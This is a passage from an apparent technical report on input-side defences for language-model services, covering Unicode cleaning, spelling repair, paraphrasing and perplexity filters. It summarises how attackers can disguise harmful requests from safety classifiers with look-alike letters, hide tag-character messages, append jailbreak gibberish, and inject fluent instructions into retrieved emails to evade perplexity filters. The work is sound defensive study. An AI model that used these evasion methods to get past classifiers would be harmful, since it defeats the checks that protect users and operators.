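The second row is the hardest to handle by rule because a wholly Cyrillic word in an English sentence may be a disguised English word or a real Russian one. For example, "сор", the Russian word for litter, looks just like "cop". UTS #39 warns that a test for such words would flag many legitimate ones because Latin and Cyrillic share so many letter shapes. A filter can reduce these false positives by flagging a Cyrillic word only if its neighbours are English and its Latin lookalike is in an English dictionary.

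### Comparing the versions and counting properties

The fifth step compares the cleaned prompt with the NFC version of the raw text, so that harmless differences in how accents are stored don't count as edits. In the example, the filter finds two edits in 39 characters. The ratio of the two lengths can also reveal inserted characters. If an attacker inserts three invisible characters after each visible one, as in one of Zhuo and colleagues' tests, the raw text is four times as long as the cleaned text.

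The filter then applies rules based on counts. It counts invisible characters and mixed-script words in the raw text, because cleaning removes them. The example has one of each. In the cleaned text, it measures the length and the share of symbols (characters other than letters, numbers and spaces). The example is 38 characters long and has one symbol, the question mark, or 2.6%. UTS #39 suggests another rule, which forbids more than four accents or similar marks on one letter, or the same mark twice in a row.

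A fixed limit on the number of unusual characters may flag a harmless prompt, such as a long pasted report with ten stray zero-width spaces. If the limit is on their rate instead, an attacker can stay below it by adding a page of clean text. Measuring the rate in each short stretch of the prompt, say 200 characters, avoids both problems reasonably well. The thresholds should be set separately for each language, using harmless prompts from the service's own logs.

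### A test on detectors of AI-written text

Shill and Nandi tested this kind of cleaning on nine programs that try to detect AI-written text. They didn't test chat models, and all their documents were in English. They set each detector to flag 1% of clean human documents, then applied several perturbations to both human and AI-written documents. They cleaned the text by removing zero-width characters, replacing look-alikes using the 47-pair table and applying NFKC.

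Inserting zero-width characters caused one detector to label 98.5% of the human documents as AI-written. Cleaning the text first reduced this to 1.0%. It restored 97% of the documents exactly. The other 3% differed because NFKC normalization had changed characters in the original text, so NFC would probably have restored nearly all of them.

The cases where cleaning restored the original text exactly are relevant to chat models too, because any model that receives the original text will behave as it would have without the attack. The false accusations depend on how these nine detectors score text, so they are less relevant to chat models.

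Look-alike characters were harder to reverse. Cleaning restored the detectors to between 86% and 104% of their normal detection rates, but only 31% of documents returned to their exact original form. Most of the inexact restorations occurred because the attack replaced the capital "I" with either a Greek or a Cyrillic character, and the table contained only the Greek one.

The researchers also compared their table with the full UTS #39 list. RAID and DetectRL are collections of human- and AI-written documents, each with its own look-alike attack.

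| | 47-pair table | Full UTS #39 list |
|---|---|---|
| Mappings to ASCII characters | 47 | 1,861 |
| Look-alikes restored in RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Look-alikes restored in DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Clean RAID documents altered | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Clean DetectRL documents altered | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Detectors with more false accusations on clean human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The small table's advantage in the bottom row may be partly due to another difference between the two set-ups. The version with the full list also reversed an attack that added extra spaces, which the 47-pair version mostly didn't, so the full-list version probably collapsed repeated spaces. When Shill and Nandi added that step to the small table, one detector made more false accusations. The fairer comparison is therefore one such detector for the small table against four for the full list, which still favours the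 small table.

The DetectRL result is a stronger reason for caution. The small table covers the characters in RAID's attack, but it missed more than a third of the look-alikes in DetectRL, which in effect served as a held-out test. A filter can use the small table to rewrite text and the full list only to compare and flag it.

Both lists need maintenance. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* adds 13,047 characters, for a total of 172,848, and the look-alike data can change with each version. A filter should therefore log which Unicode version it used and flag any character that isn't in that version. NFC and NFKC are more stable, because the Consortium guarantees they will always give the same result for existing characters.

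### Cleaning silently, flagging or blocking

Silent cleaning suits changes that are usually innocent and easy to reverse, such as an accent stored as a separate character or a stray zero-width space from a web page. It doesn't interrupt the user, but if the filter makes a mistake, the user won't know why the model's response is wrong. If the service doesn't log what it cleaned, nobody will notice an attack in progress.

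Flagging passes the prompt on with a warning. The service can combine the warning with other evidence, for example by making the safety classifier stricter for that prompt or by sending the conversation to a reviewer. UTS #39 recommends using its character data mainly in this way, as one of several factors in deciding whether to alert a user.

Blocking is appropriate only for patterns with no plausible legitimate use, such as a long run of tag characters outside a flag emoji. Users can't see the invisible character that caused a rejection, so the error message should name it and offer a cleaned version of the input to send instead. For registering names, the Consortium suggests a similar "soft no", which the user can appeal by giving more information. Its email rules also describe milder responses, such as underlining a suspicious address or not turning it into a link.

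For the example prompt, the filter would pass the cleaned text to the model and record a flag. Web pages often contain zero-width spaces, but a Cyrillic letter inside an English word is less likely to be an accident. It can still happen when someone who types in two languages forgets to switch keyboards, so a single case doesn't justify blocking the prompt.

When the hidden characters come from a document, the user who supplied it may be the victim of the attack. Deleting a hidden instruction protects the model, but the service should also tell the user that the document contained one.

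### One text for the classifier and the model

When a safety classifier screens prompts for the main model, both must receive the same cleaned text, because an attacker can exploit any difference between their inputs.

Filtering can make a service less safe if the classifier reads the raw prompt and the main model reads the cleaned one. An attacker can disguise a harmful request with look-alike letters so that the classifier misses it. The filter then restores the letters and gives the main model a readable harmful request. Without the filter, the main model might have failed to understand the disguised version.

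The reverse arrangement fails too. If the classifier reads the cleaned prompt and the main model reads the raw one, the filter deletes any message written in tag characters before the prompt reaches the classifier. The main model still receives the message and may decode part of it.

The rule also applies to every later change. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, recommends treating transformed content as untrusted until a check reclassifies it. A service that corrects spelling, translates the prompt or adds a document after the safety check needs to run the check again on the result. When a person has to approve a text, the screen should also show the version the model will read.

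The classifier may also read other versions of the input, as long as it always reads the one that goes to the model. For instance, it can check an NFKC copy for words in unusual letter styles, and the service can act if either version looks harmful. The extra check will find more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

### Legitimate text that the rules can damage

The Unicode Consortium wrote UTS #39 for identifiers, where strict rules do little harm because people can choose another name. Prompts are more like the display name in an email address, where the Consortium allows mixed scripts, symbols and emoji. A prompt filter that used the standard's strictest rules would therefore flag many harmless prompts.

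A rule that deletes every zero-width character can damage text in Persian and Indic scripts. In a Persian example from the 2026 edition of the Unicode Consortium's standard, adding a zero-width non-joiner to the same letters changes the meaning from "names of" to "a letter". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without a non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka looks wrong without a zero-width joiner.

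The standard describes where to keep these characters. A non-joiner may appear between two letters that would otherwise connect in a cursive script such as Persian. In Indic scripts, either character may follow a virama, a sign that removes the vowel built into the preceding consonant, if further conditions hold. No position inside an English word meets these conditions, so a filter can keep the exemption and still clean "much" in the example. Tamil needs a narrower exemption because it uses a joiner in only one sequence, and in most other places where the general rule permits one, adding it makes no visible difference.

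Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Japanese don't put visible spaces between words, and a zero-width space can mark where a line may break. Deleting it leaves the visible words unchanged, so Lowry-Duda and colleagues could remove it from all their books. But a zero-width space in these languages isn't evidence of an attack, and a rule that counts invisible characters should ignore it there.

Many emoji, including the spiral-eyed face that Di Cristofaro describes, need their invisible characters. A filter can keep the invisible characters that belong to a sequence on Unicode's published emoji lists and delete the others. The same exemption covers the tag characters in flag emoji.

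Neither NFC nor NFKC removes the accents from names such as "José" or "Nguyễn", but cruder rules that delete all accents or allow only ASCII characters damage these names. The limit of four marks per letter doesn't affect Vietnamese, whose letters carry at most two. The full look-alike list can damage Turkish text because it treats "ı" as a look-alike of "i". Replacing only letters from a different script avoids this, since both are Latin.

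**Mathematics and science.** NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105 and 2¼ into 21⁄4, so the model would solve a different problem. Look-alike tables can also damage formulas. Shill and Nandi's table changes the Greek "ρ", a symbol for density, into "p", which often stands for pressure. Such errors would rarely have appeared in their English documents. Many normal expressions also mix scripts, including "kΩ" for kilohms and "hν" for the energy of a photon. The filter should use NFC and replace a look-alike only if the result is a dictionary word, so that it restores "rent" but leaves "hν" unchanged.

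Program code contains many symbols. They make up 12 of the 32 characters (37.5%) in the line `if (a[i] != b[i]) { return -1; }`, compared with 2.6% in the example prompt. A limit that suits ordinary prose would therefore reject input from most programmers. Collapsing repeated spaces, which Shill and Nandi recommend for detectors, would break programs in Python, where indentation is part of the syntax.

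A filter can exempt blocks of code from the rules on symbols and spaces. The exemption shouldn't cover invisible characters, because an attacker could then get them past the filter by marking a prompt as code. But programmers sometimes ask about a stray character that has broken their program. The filter can replace it with a visible label such as "U+200B", so that the model can answer without receiving the character itself.

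Harmless prompts can mix scripts, as when Russian writers use product names in Latin letters or Japanese writers use English words. Testing each word for mixed scripts, instead of the whole prompt, prevents most false alarms. Some words mix scripts deliberately, and UTS #39 lists examples such as "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE". Treating a hyphen as the end of a word exempts "Toys-Я-Us" but not "HλLF-LIFE".

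The standard also defines several levels of strictness. A moderate level allows Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek, whose letters are the easiest to confuse with Latin ones. This level suits a service with users in many countries, but a service with many Russian or Greek users should flag mixed words rather than block them. On social media, where people often choose look-alikes and decorative letters for style, silent cleaning will usually be better than flagging or blocking.

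### Misspellings in ordinary letters

Misspellings such as "teh" pass all these rules, as Shill and Nandi's results confirm. They measured each document's similarity to its original by the three-character sequences the two shared, and misspelled documents scored 0.991 both before and after cleaning. Of these documents, 22% matched their originals exactly, but only because the program that added misspellings had found nothing to change. To recognise "teh" as an error, a program needs information about which words exist and which one the writer probably meant.

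## Repairing misspelled words before the model reads them

To repair a misspelling such as "teh", a program has to guess which word the writer meant. Correct guesses can restore much of the accuracy that a model loses to typos. A wrong guess can do more harm than the typo, because it gives the model a fluent sentence with a different meaning.

A service can repair prompts in four main ways. It can run a spelling corrector, train a small model to restore damaged text (a trained normaliser), have another language model paraphrase the prompt, or instruct the main model to rewrite the prompt before answering it.

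### Why misspellings need context

The simplest corrector replaces an unknown word with the nearest word in a dictionary. This fails on "How much is teh rent?" because "tech" and "ten" are each one edit from "teh" by Levenshtein distance, while "the" is two edits away.

Classic spelling correctors give each candidate word w a score that also takes the sentence into account:

score(w) = P(w | surrounding words) × P("teh" | w)

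The first factor is the probability that w appears in that position. The second is the probability that someone who means w types "teh". The figures in the table are invented.

| Candidate | Edits from "teh" | Probability of the word here | Probability of typing "teh" for it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| tech | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
| ten | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

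"The" scores 600 times as high as "tech", entirely because of the surrounding words. Context matters even more when a typo spells a real word, such as "form" for "from", because both are in the dictionary.

Moffett and Dhingra found that GNU Aspell, a free spelling checker, restored 47% of isolated words with typos, compared with 57% for people and 66% for GPT-4. They then put single misspelled words into abstracts of academic papers and tested Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. It restored about 73% of the words when given the abstract, up from 53% without it. But even with the abstract, it restored only about half of the words it had missed in isolation, and it failed on 7% of those it had previously restored.

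### Recognising words in front of a classifier

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a small neural network in front of a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The network, a word recogniser, reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation.

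The recogniser had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the researchers trained it on reviews with typos they had added. They compared three ways of handling a word it couldn't identify: leaving the word unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or consulting a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

The researchers attacked the classifier by trying every permitted edit to a sentence until the answer changed. The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 Google language model they had trained for this task.

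| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial retraining | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, "a" for unknown words | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version that replaced unknown words with "a" withstood attacks slightly better than the most accurate version, which added the second recogniser, even though it predicted 10.6% of words wrongly, compared with 6.9%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which is the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of edits tried. If 100 edits to a word produce 30 different outputs, the attacker has 30 different inputs to try on the classifier. For models like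 BERT, sensitivity averaged 30.3% when unknown words stayed unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with "a".

However, replacing unknown words lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% in a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, because the recogniser changed correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not reduce accuracy on clean text, and it kept accuracy at 81.5% after two edits, compared with 31% for the undefended model. The test had only 200 examples, but leaving unknown words alone is the safer rule for a chat model. Replacing one rare word with "a" usually doesn't change whether a film review is positive or negative, but it makes a question about that word impossible to answer.

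The attacks never changed the first or last letter of a word, and the recogniser's representation depends on those letters. An attacker who also changed them would probably do better, just as Charmer defeated another defence once it could use characters outside the lowercase alphabet.

### Rule-based and trained normalisers

*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) presented Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer, an alternative that required less computation. It was meant to supplement retraining, and engineers could update it by writing a new function. The program removes inserted characters, replaces look-alikes and restores a list of toxic words that users often censor with symbols. If a word contains many punctuation marks and doesn't look like a web address, the program removes the marks and joins the remaining single letters. It processed about 77 texts per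 second on one server processor.

Bitton and colleagues tested it with five hate-speech classifiers that other researchers had already trained on examples people wrote to fool them. The table gives the average scores on one of their two hate-speech tests.

| Perturbation | Without the normaliser | With the normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5% | 74.3% |
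| Punctuation inside words | 48.5% | 57.9% |
| Typos | 59.6% | 59.6% |

The developers limited the normaliser to simple string operations because anything that required knowledge of words would have used too much computing power, so despite its name, it doesn't correct spelling. When security specialists wrote 98 hateful messages to evade the system, half the time with access to its code, the normaliser raised the average score only from 39.5% to 41.3%. Many of the messages contained typos or symbols in place of letters, which the normaliser doesn't repair. The developers recommend combining it with retraining.

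A trained normaliser learns repairs from pairs of damaged and clean words. Moffett and Dhingra trained ByT5, a small model that reads bytes instead of tokens, and tested it on isolated words. After training on look-alike characters, it restored 79% of words containing them, more than people did. After training only on typos and words respelled by sound, it restored 22% of the words with look-alike characters. After training on typos, it restored about 45% of words with typos, no better than the spelling checker Aspell. A trained normaliser is therefore most useful for damage that ordinary spelling checkers handle poorly and that its developers can collect examples of in advance.

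The researchers also used ByT5 to protect Mistral 7B, an open model, which they asked to identify hateful, offensive and toxic comments. They measured its AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Look-alike characters in half the words lowered the AUC from 0.80 to 0.65, and repair raised it to 0.77. ByT5 processed only words with characters outside ASCII, which avoided most unnecessary changes but would leave ordinary typos such as "teh" uncorrected.

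### Paraphrasing the whole prompt

Paraphrasing rewrites every sentence, including those without errors. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested it as a defense by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. Unlike typos, the attacks they tested were strings of 20 near-gibberish tokens, found by a search program, that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it.

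| Model | Attack | Attack, then paraphrase | Harmful request without the gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The figures are attack success rates. Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the gibberish's effect for Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca's results show that it couldn't make a model refuse requests it would have answered without the gibberish. Answer quality on ordinary instructions fell by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, which may explain part of the loss.

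These results provide little evidence about typos. A paraphraser can drop gibberish without losing any of the request, but it has to interpret a misspelt word, and if it guesses wrong, the original spelling is lost. Jain and colleagues recommend paraphrasing mainly for prompts that a detector has already flagged. They also found an input that made another paraphrasing model, Llama 2, output a ten-token attack string exactly, although their search required access to that model's weights.

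### Telling the model to rewrite first

The main model can also do the repair itself. Zhuo and colleagues told models that a problem contained invisible, meaningless characters and instructed them to remove these, understand the text and then answer. In a further test, they showed the model one worked example of a rewrite. They didn't test the worked example in thinking mode. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-30B on GSM8K arithmetic problems.

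| Mode and invisible characters per visible one | No instruction | Instruction | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, one | 57.5% | 72.8% | Not tested |
| Not thinking, one | 43.4% | 66.0% | 78.8% |
| Not thinking, two | 4.7% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| Not thinking, three | 2.6% | 3.1% | 8.5% |

An example helped Llama 3.1 70B even more. With one invisible character per visible one, it scored 10.0% without help, 16.2% with the instruction and 50.8% with the example.

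The benefit depends on whether the rewrite is correct. Without an instruction, Qwen3-30B in non-thinking mode wrote out a correct clean version of the problem in 22% of its responses. With the instruction, 82% of responses contained a correct version and 17% contained a faulty one. The model solved 76% of the problems it had rewritten correctly and 28% of those it had rewritten wrongly. These shares are approximate because the researchers used Qwen3-30B to sort the responses.

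Deleting the characters with a filter would be better here, since it restores the original text exactly, and the model scores 94.1% on the original text. A rewrite instruction makes more sense for damage that no fixed rule can reverse, but Zhuo and colleagues didn't test it on misspellings.

### Korean typos and selective reasoning

A spelling corrector can fail on ordinary typing errors in Korean, which is written in syllable blocks made of letters called jamo. The block "감" contains three jamo, and omitting the last one gives "가", which is also a valid syllable. The word "감기" (a cold) then becomes "가기" (going). Other errors break up the block and leave loose jamo.

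Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, applied five kinds of error to 35,030 multiple-choice exam questions: a jamo from a neighbouring key, a missing final consonant, a repeated jamo, jamo in the wrong order and a missing space. These categories cover 96% of the errors in a large collection of real Korean input. They damaged 5% to 25% of the syllables (or spaces) in each question but left the answer options intact. In four models with up to 7.8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by as much as 10 points, while missing spaces had almost no effect.

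They then tried KoGEC, a Korean grammar corrector. It repaired some questions and left others unchanged. In one badly damaged question, it dropped "accounting" from "accounting information", leaving a fluent question about information in general. On questions with neighbouring-key errors, using KoGEC lowered the accuracy of all four models by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

Their own method doesn't repair the text. It uses a probe to detect typos from the model's internal activity, then tells the model to reason step by step only on the questions that the probe flags. To build the probe, they recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of clean and damaged questions. They did this at every layer (stage of processing) and chose the layer with the highest value of

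J = (distance between the two group averages)² ÷ (spread of the clean group + spread of the damaged group)

A high J means that the two groups are far apart and each is compact. At that layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 176 questions from a different exam. The classifier also worked when they trained it on three kinds of jamo error and tested it on the fourth, with an average AUC between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the model.

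If the probability of a typo exceeds a threshold, the model reasons for up to 1,024 tokens. Otherwise, it answers directly in at most eight tokens. The table gives the accuracy of A.X-3.1-Light, a model from the Korean company SK Telecom.

| Treatment | Clean | Neighbouring key | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.5% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Warning that there may be typos | 50.8% | 46.9% | 47.0% |
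| KoGEC first | 49.5% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Reasoning on every question | 57.1% | 52.5% | 52.1% |
| Reasoning only when the probe detects typos | 49.6% | 49.8% | 51.0% |

Warning the model helped little when it still had to answer immediately. Reasoning helped much more, but it improved results on clean questions even more than on damaged ones, so much of the gain probably comes from solving problems more carefully rather than from reading typos better. A.X-3.1-Light also benefited more than the other models. For Qwen3-4B, reasoning on every question added only about a point on the same two kinds of error.

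Selective reasoning used about 37% fewer output tokens on average than reasoning on every question. Lee and Lee measured the probe's contribution by comparing it with randomly choosing the same number of questions for reasoning. The probe made almost no difference at the lowest error rate and added 0.8 to 2.3 points at the highest. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which services that use a commercial model through an interface don't have.

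### When repair changes the meaning

Suppose a programmer asks, "Why does teh server ignore Jon's Referer header?" The Referer header gives a server the address of the page a visitor came from. "Referer" began as a misspelling of "referrer" but is now the header's official name.

| Word | Likely correction | Edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| teh | the | 2 | Correct |
| Jon | John | 1 | Wrong person |
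| Referer | Referrer | 1 | Wrong header name |

Limiting the number of edits can't solve this problem, because the correct repair needs more edits than either wrong one. Context strongly favours "the" over other repairs of "teh", but it can't distinguish Jon from John. It may even favour "Referrer", the normal English spelling.

A safer corrector first marks text that it must not change, including code, web addresses, quotations, numbers and capitalised words in the middle of a sentence. It then scores the remaining words and replaces one only if the best candidate scores far higher than both the original spelling and the next-best candidate. In the example, it would change only "teh". The drawback is that it would leave "Lodnon" uncorrected.

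A spelling corrector needs a larger dictionary to handle dialect and rare words. If a Scottish parent writes "the bairn has a fever", meaning a child, a corrector that lacks the word might change it to "brain". It could also change "ileum", part of the small intestine, to "ilium", a bone in the hip. Adding terms from the service's own logs and documents reduces such errors, though someone should check the list to keep out common typos.

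Even a small error rate adds up over a prompt. If a corrector wrongly changes 0.5% of correctly spelled words, and the errors are independent, it changes at least one word in about 10% of clean 20-word prompts (1 − 0.995^20) and 63% of clean 200-word prompts. The first test of any corrector should therefore be how often it changes clean prompts from the service's own users.

A system can limit the harm from bad corrections by giving the model both the original text, labeled as such, and the repaired version, labeled as a suggestion. The model can then ignore a repair that is wrong, but the prompt is longer and the safety classifier must also read both versions.

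## Detecting perturbed prompts by their perplexity

A perplexity detector flags prompts that contain unusually improbable tokens. It needs no dictionary, table of look-alike characters or examples of attacks, so in principle it can respond to a perturbation that nobody anticipated. In published tests, it caught most machine-generated gibberish but almost no attacks in fluent language. There is less evidence on typos, and a few typos can raise a prompt's perplexity less than a line of harmless program code does.

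### From probabilities to a score

A language model processes a text from left to right. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, its surprise is −ln p, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the n tokens of a text:

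perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(token t | all the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

The next table shows scores for the question "What time does the museum close?" with and without the typo "teh". The probabilities are invented, and the table omits the first word and the question mark for simplicity.

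| Token | Probability, clean | Surprise | Probability, with typo | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| does | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.7 | | |
| te | | | 0.0002 | 8.5 |
| h | | | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| museum | 0.002 | 6.2 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| close | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | | 2.54 | | 4.04 |

The typo raises the perplexity from about 13 to 57 because it replaces one likely token with two less likely ones and makes the next word slightly harder to predict. But "museum" has a surprise of 6.2 nats even in the clean question, because many other nouns could have followed. Harmless names, numbers and rare words also have high surprise, so one surprising token is poor evidence that a prompt has been perturbed.

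### Choosing what to score

Using the main model to score prompts usually takes the least extra computation. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that a good implementation may need none, because the model already calculates the token probabilities used to compute perplexity. However, a company that uses a commercial model through an API may not receive these probabilities, in which case it has to run a small open model itself.

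Perplexity scores from different models aren't comparable. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the same web text, full of artificial typos, with four small language models, and average perplexity ranged from 31.9 to 39.7. Anyone who replaces or retrains the scoring model therefore has to set the threshold again.

The perplexity score should cover only text that an attacker could have written, because averaging in a long, clean system prompt would hide damage in a short message. Shi and colleagues scored only the email that the model had retrieved. The scoring model should still process the system prompt first, because the opening words of a message are harder to predict without context.

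### Whole prompts and windows

Suppose that a prompt has 300 tokens with an average surprise of 3 nats, which gives a perplexity of 20. If ten tokens are damaged and have a surprise of 9 nats each, the new average is

(290 × 3 + 10 × 9) ÷ 300 = 3.2 nats

and the perplexity rises only to 24.5. Ordinary differences in topic and style can easily have a larger effect.

A windowed detector averages the surprise over short stretches of the prompt and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. If the ten damaged tokens are next to each other, a ten-token window over them averages 9 nats, or a perplexity of about 8,100. The next table compares this with other cases, assuming every undamaged token has a surprise of exactly 3 nats.

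| Prompt of 300 tokens | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Perplexity of the highest ten-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prose | 20 | 20 |
| One typo that affects three tokens | 21 | 122 |
| Ten damaged tokens in a row | 24.5 | 8,100 |
| The same ten tokens, split between two windows | 24.5 | 403 |
| Harmless prose with ten tokens of code at 5.5 nats each | 22 | 245 |

The example uses three affected tokens for the typo because Tao and colleagues found that changing one character disturbed about that many. The typo's ten-token window averages (3 × 9 + 7 × 3) ÷ 10 = 4.8 nats per token. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the code. A quotation in a language that the scoring model predicts poorly causes the same problem.

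The fourth row shows the weakness of windows that don't overlap. If a boundary falls in the middle of the damaged stretch, each window contains only half of it. Moving the window along one token at a time solves this and adds little computation, since the detector can reuse the surprise it has already calculated for each token.

The best window is roughly as long as the perturbed span. A longer window dilutes the perturbed tokens with clean ones, while a shorter one reacts too strongly to single rare words.

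### Setting the threshold

The service should set the threshold using harmless prompts from its own logs. It chooses a false positive rate, such as 1%, then scores, say, 10,000 of these prompts and places the threshold just below the 100th highest score. With only 200 prompts, two would be above the threshold, and its position would depend on which odd prompts happened to be in the sample. The service should then check the rate on a fresh set of prompts, because Khan and P's warning scores show how much it can drift when the tasks or languages change.

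A windowed detector's threshold must be based on the highest window perplexity in each prompt. A threshold based on individual windows would cause far too many false alarms on long prompts. Suppose that each harmless window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold and that the windows are independent. A 300-token prompt has 30 separate ten-token windows, so its chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.999^30, or 3%. For a 3,000-token document, the chance is 26%. A service that handles both should set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

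Separate thresholds for program code and for each major language also reduce false alarms, but an attacker can try to make a prompt look like code so that the higher threshold applies.

### The original test on gibberish

Jain and colleagues ran the experiment that made perplexity a standard baseline, using the 20-token gibberish strings described in the previous section. They tested five open chat models with about six or seven billion parameters, and each model computed the perplexity of its own prompts. The whole-prompt filter caught every attack on four models and 99% on the fifth, ChatGLM. A filter with ten-token windows caught every attack on all five.

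They then ran the filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection for testing how well chat models respond. The table gives the share of these prompts that each filter flagged by mistake.

| Scoring model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

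Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting about one in ten harmless requests would be unacceptable for a service. They thought the perplexity score was more useful for deciding which prompts need another defence, or for identifying malicious users.

These false positive rates depend heavily on the threshold, which was set at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of short harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter without the gibberish. Ordinary users write about far more subjects, and in more varied styles, than AdvBench covers. A maximum also depends on the single most unusual prompt in the set. The experiment therefore shows that the gibberish scored far above plain harmful requests, but not how many attacks the filter would catch at a chosen false positive rate such as 1%.

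The researchers also set the search program to favor strings with low perplexity. At the strongest setting before the attack stopped working, almost all the strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. At that setting, the strings made the models barely more likely to comply than the harmful request alone did.

Shorter strings were generally harder to catch. When the attack also aimed for low perplexity, ten-token strings passed the ten-token windows 32% of the time, compared with 17% for 20-token strings and 27% for five-token strings. The ten-token strings also made the models comply more often than the 20-token strings did (52% compared with 32%). A typo usually damages even fewer tokens, and it only has to change how the model or a classifier interprets one word, not force the model to comply.

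### Adding the length of the prompt

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tried to reduce false alarms by considering prompt length as well as perplexity. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) describe the method in *Breaking the Assumptions*. Nearly 90% of the gibberish attacks had a perplexity above 1,000 under the scoring model, and the best simple threshold was close to that value. Because some harmless prompts also exceeded it, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to separate these prompts from attacks using both perplexity and token count.

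Giving a classifier the prompt's length helps because the average surprise per token is less stable in short prompts. If one rare name has a surprise of 12 nats and every other token has 3, a five-token prompt containing the name has a perplexity of 122, while a 300-token prompt has 21. The classifier can then accept a higher perplexity in a short prompt.

But unlike a plain threshold, such a classifier needs examples of attacks for training. If it is trained on prompts that end in a long gibberish string, it may not detect typos scattered through a sentence. Alon and Kamfonas also acknowledged that their method fails on attacks written by people.

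### Google's test on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against a different threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar entry that the model retrieves. They generated the attacks with three programs. Beam Search produces strings of unrelated tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce instructions in ordinary language.

The filter worked fairly well against Beam Search on Gemini 1.5.

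| Model under attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with attacks developed on another model | 90% | 0.6% |

A window of 20 tokens worked best among the lengths compared, with a detection rate of 81% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Jain and colleagues had found 10 tokens best for their attacks, which supports choosing the window length to suit the attack. Detection rates were lower than in the 2023 test, perhaps because Beam Search favours probable tokens, and perhaps because the researchers set the threshold on harmless emails.

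On the newer Gemini 2.0, the researchers set the threshold at a false positive rate of 1% and included attacks written in ordinary language. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Changing the threshold would have helped little, because the instructions generated by Actor Critic and TAP do not raise perplexity significantly. The researchers considered even a 1% false positive rate high, and warned that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic.

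### Following the uncertainty along the prompt

A newer method looks for a lasting change within the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token before that token arrives:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

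Entropy is low if one continuation is almost certain and high if many are plausible. Unlike surprise, it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

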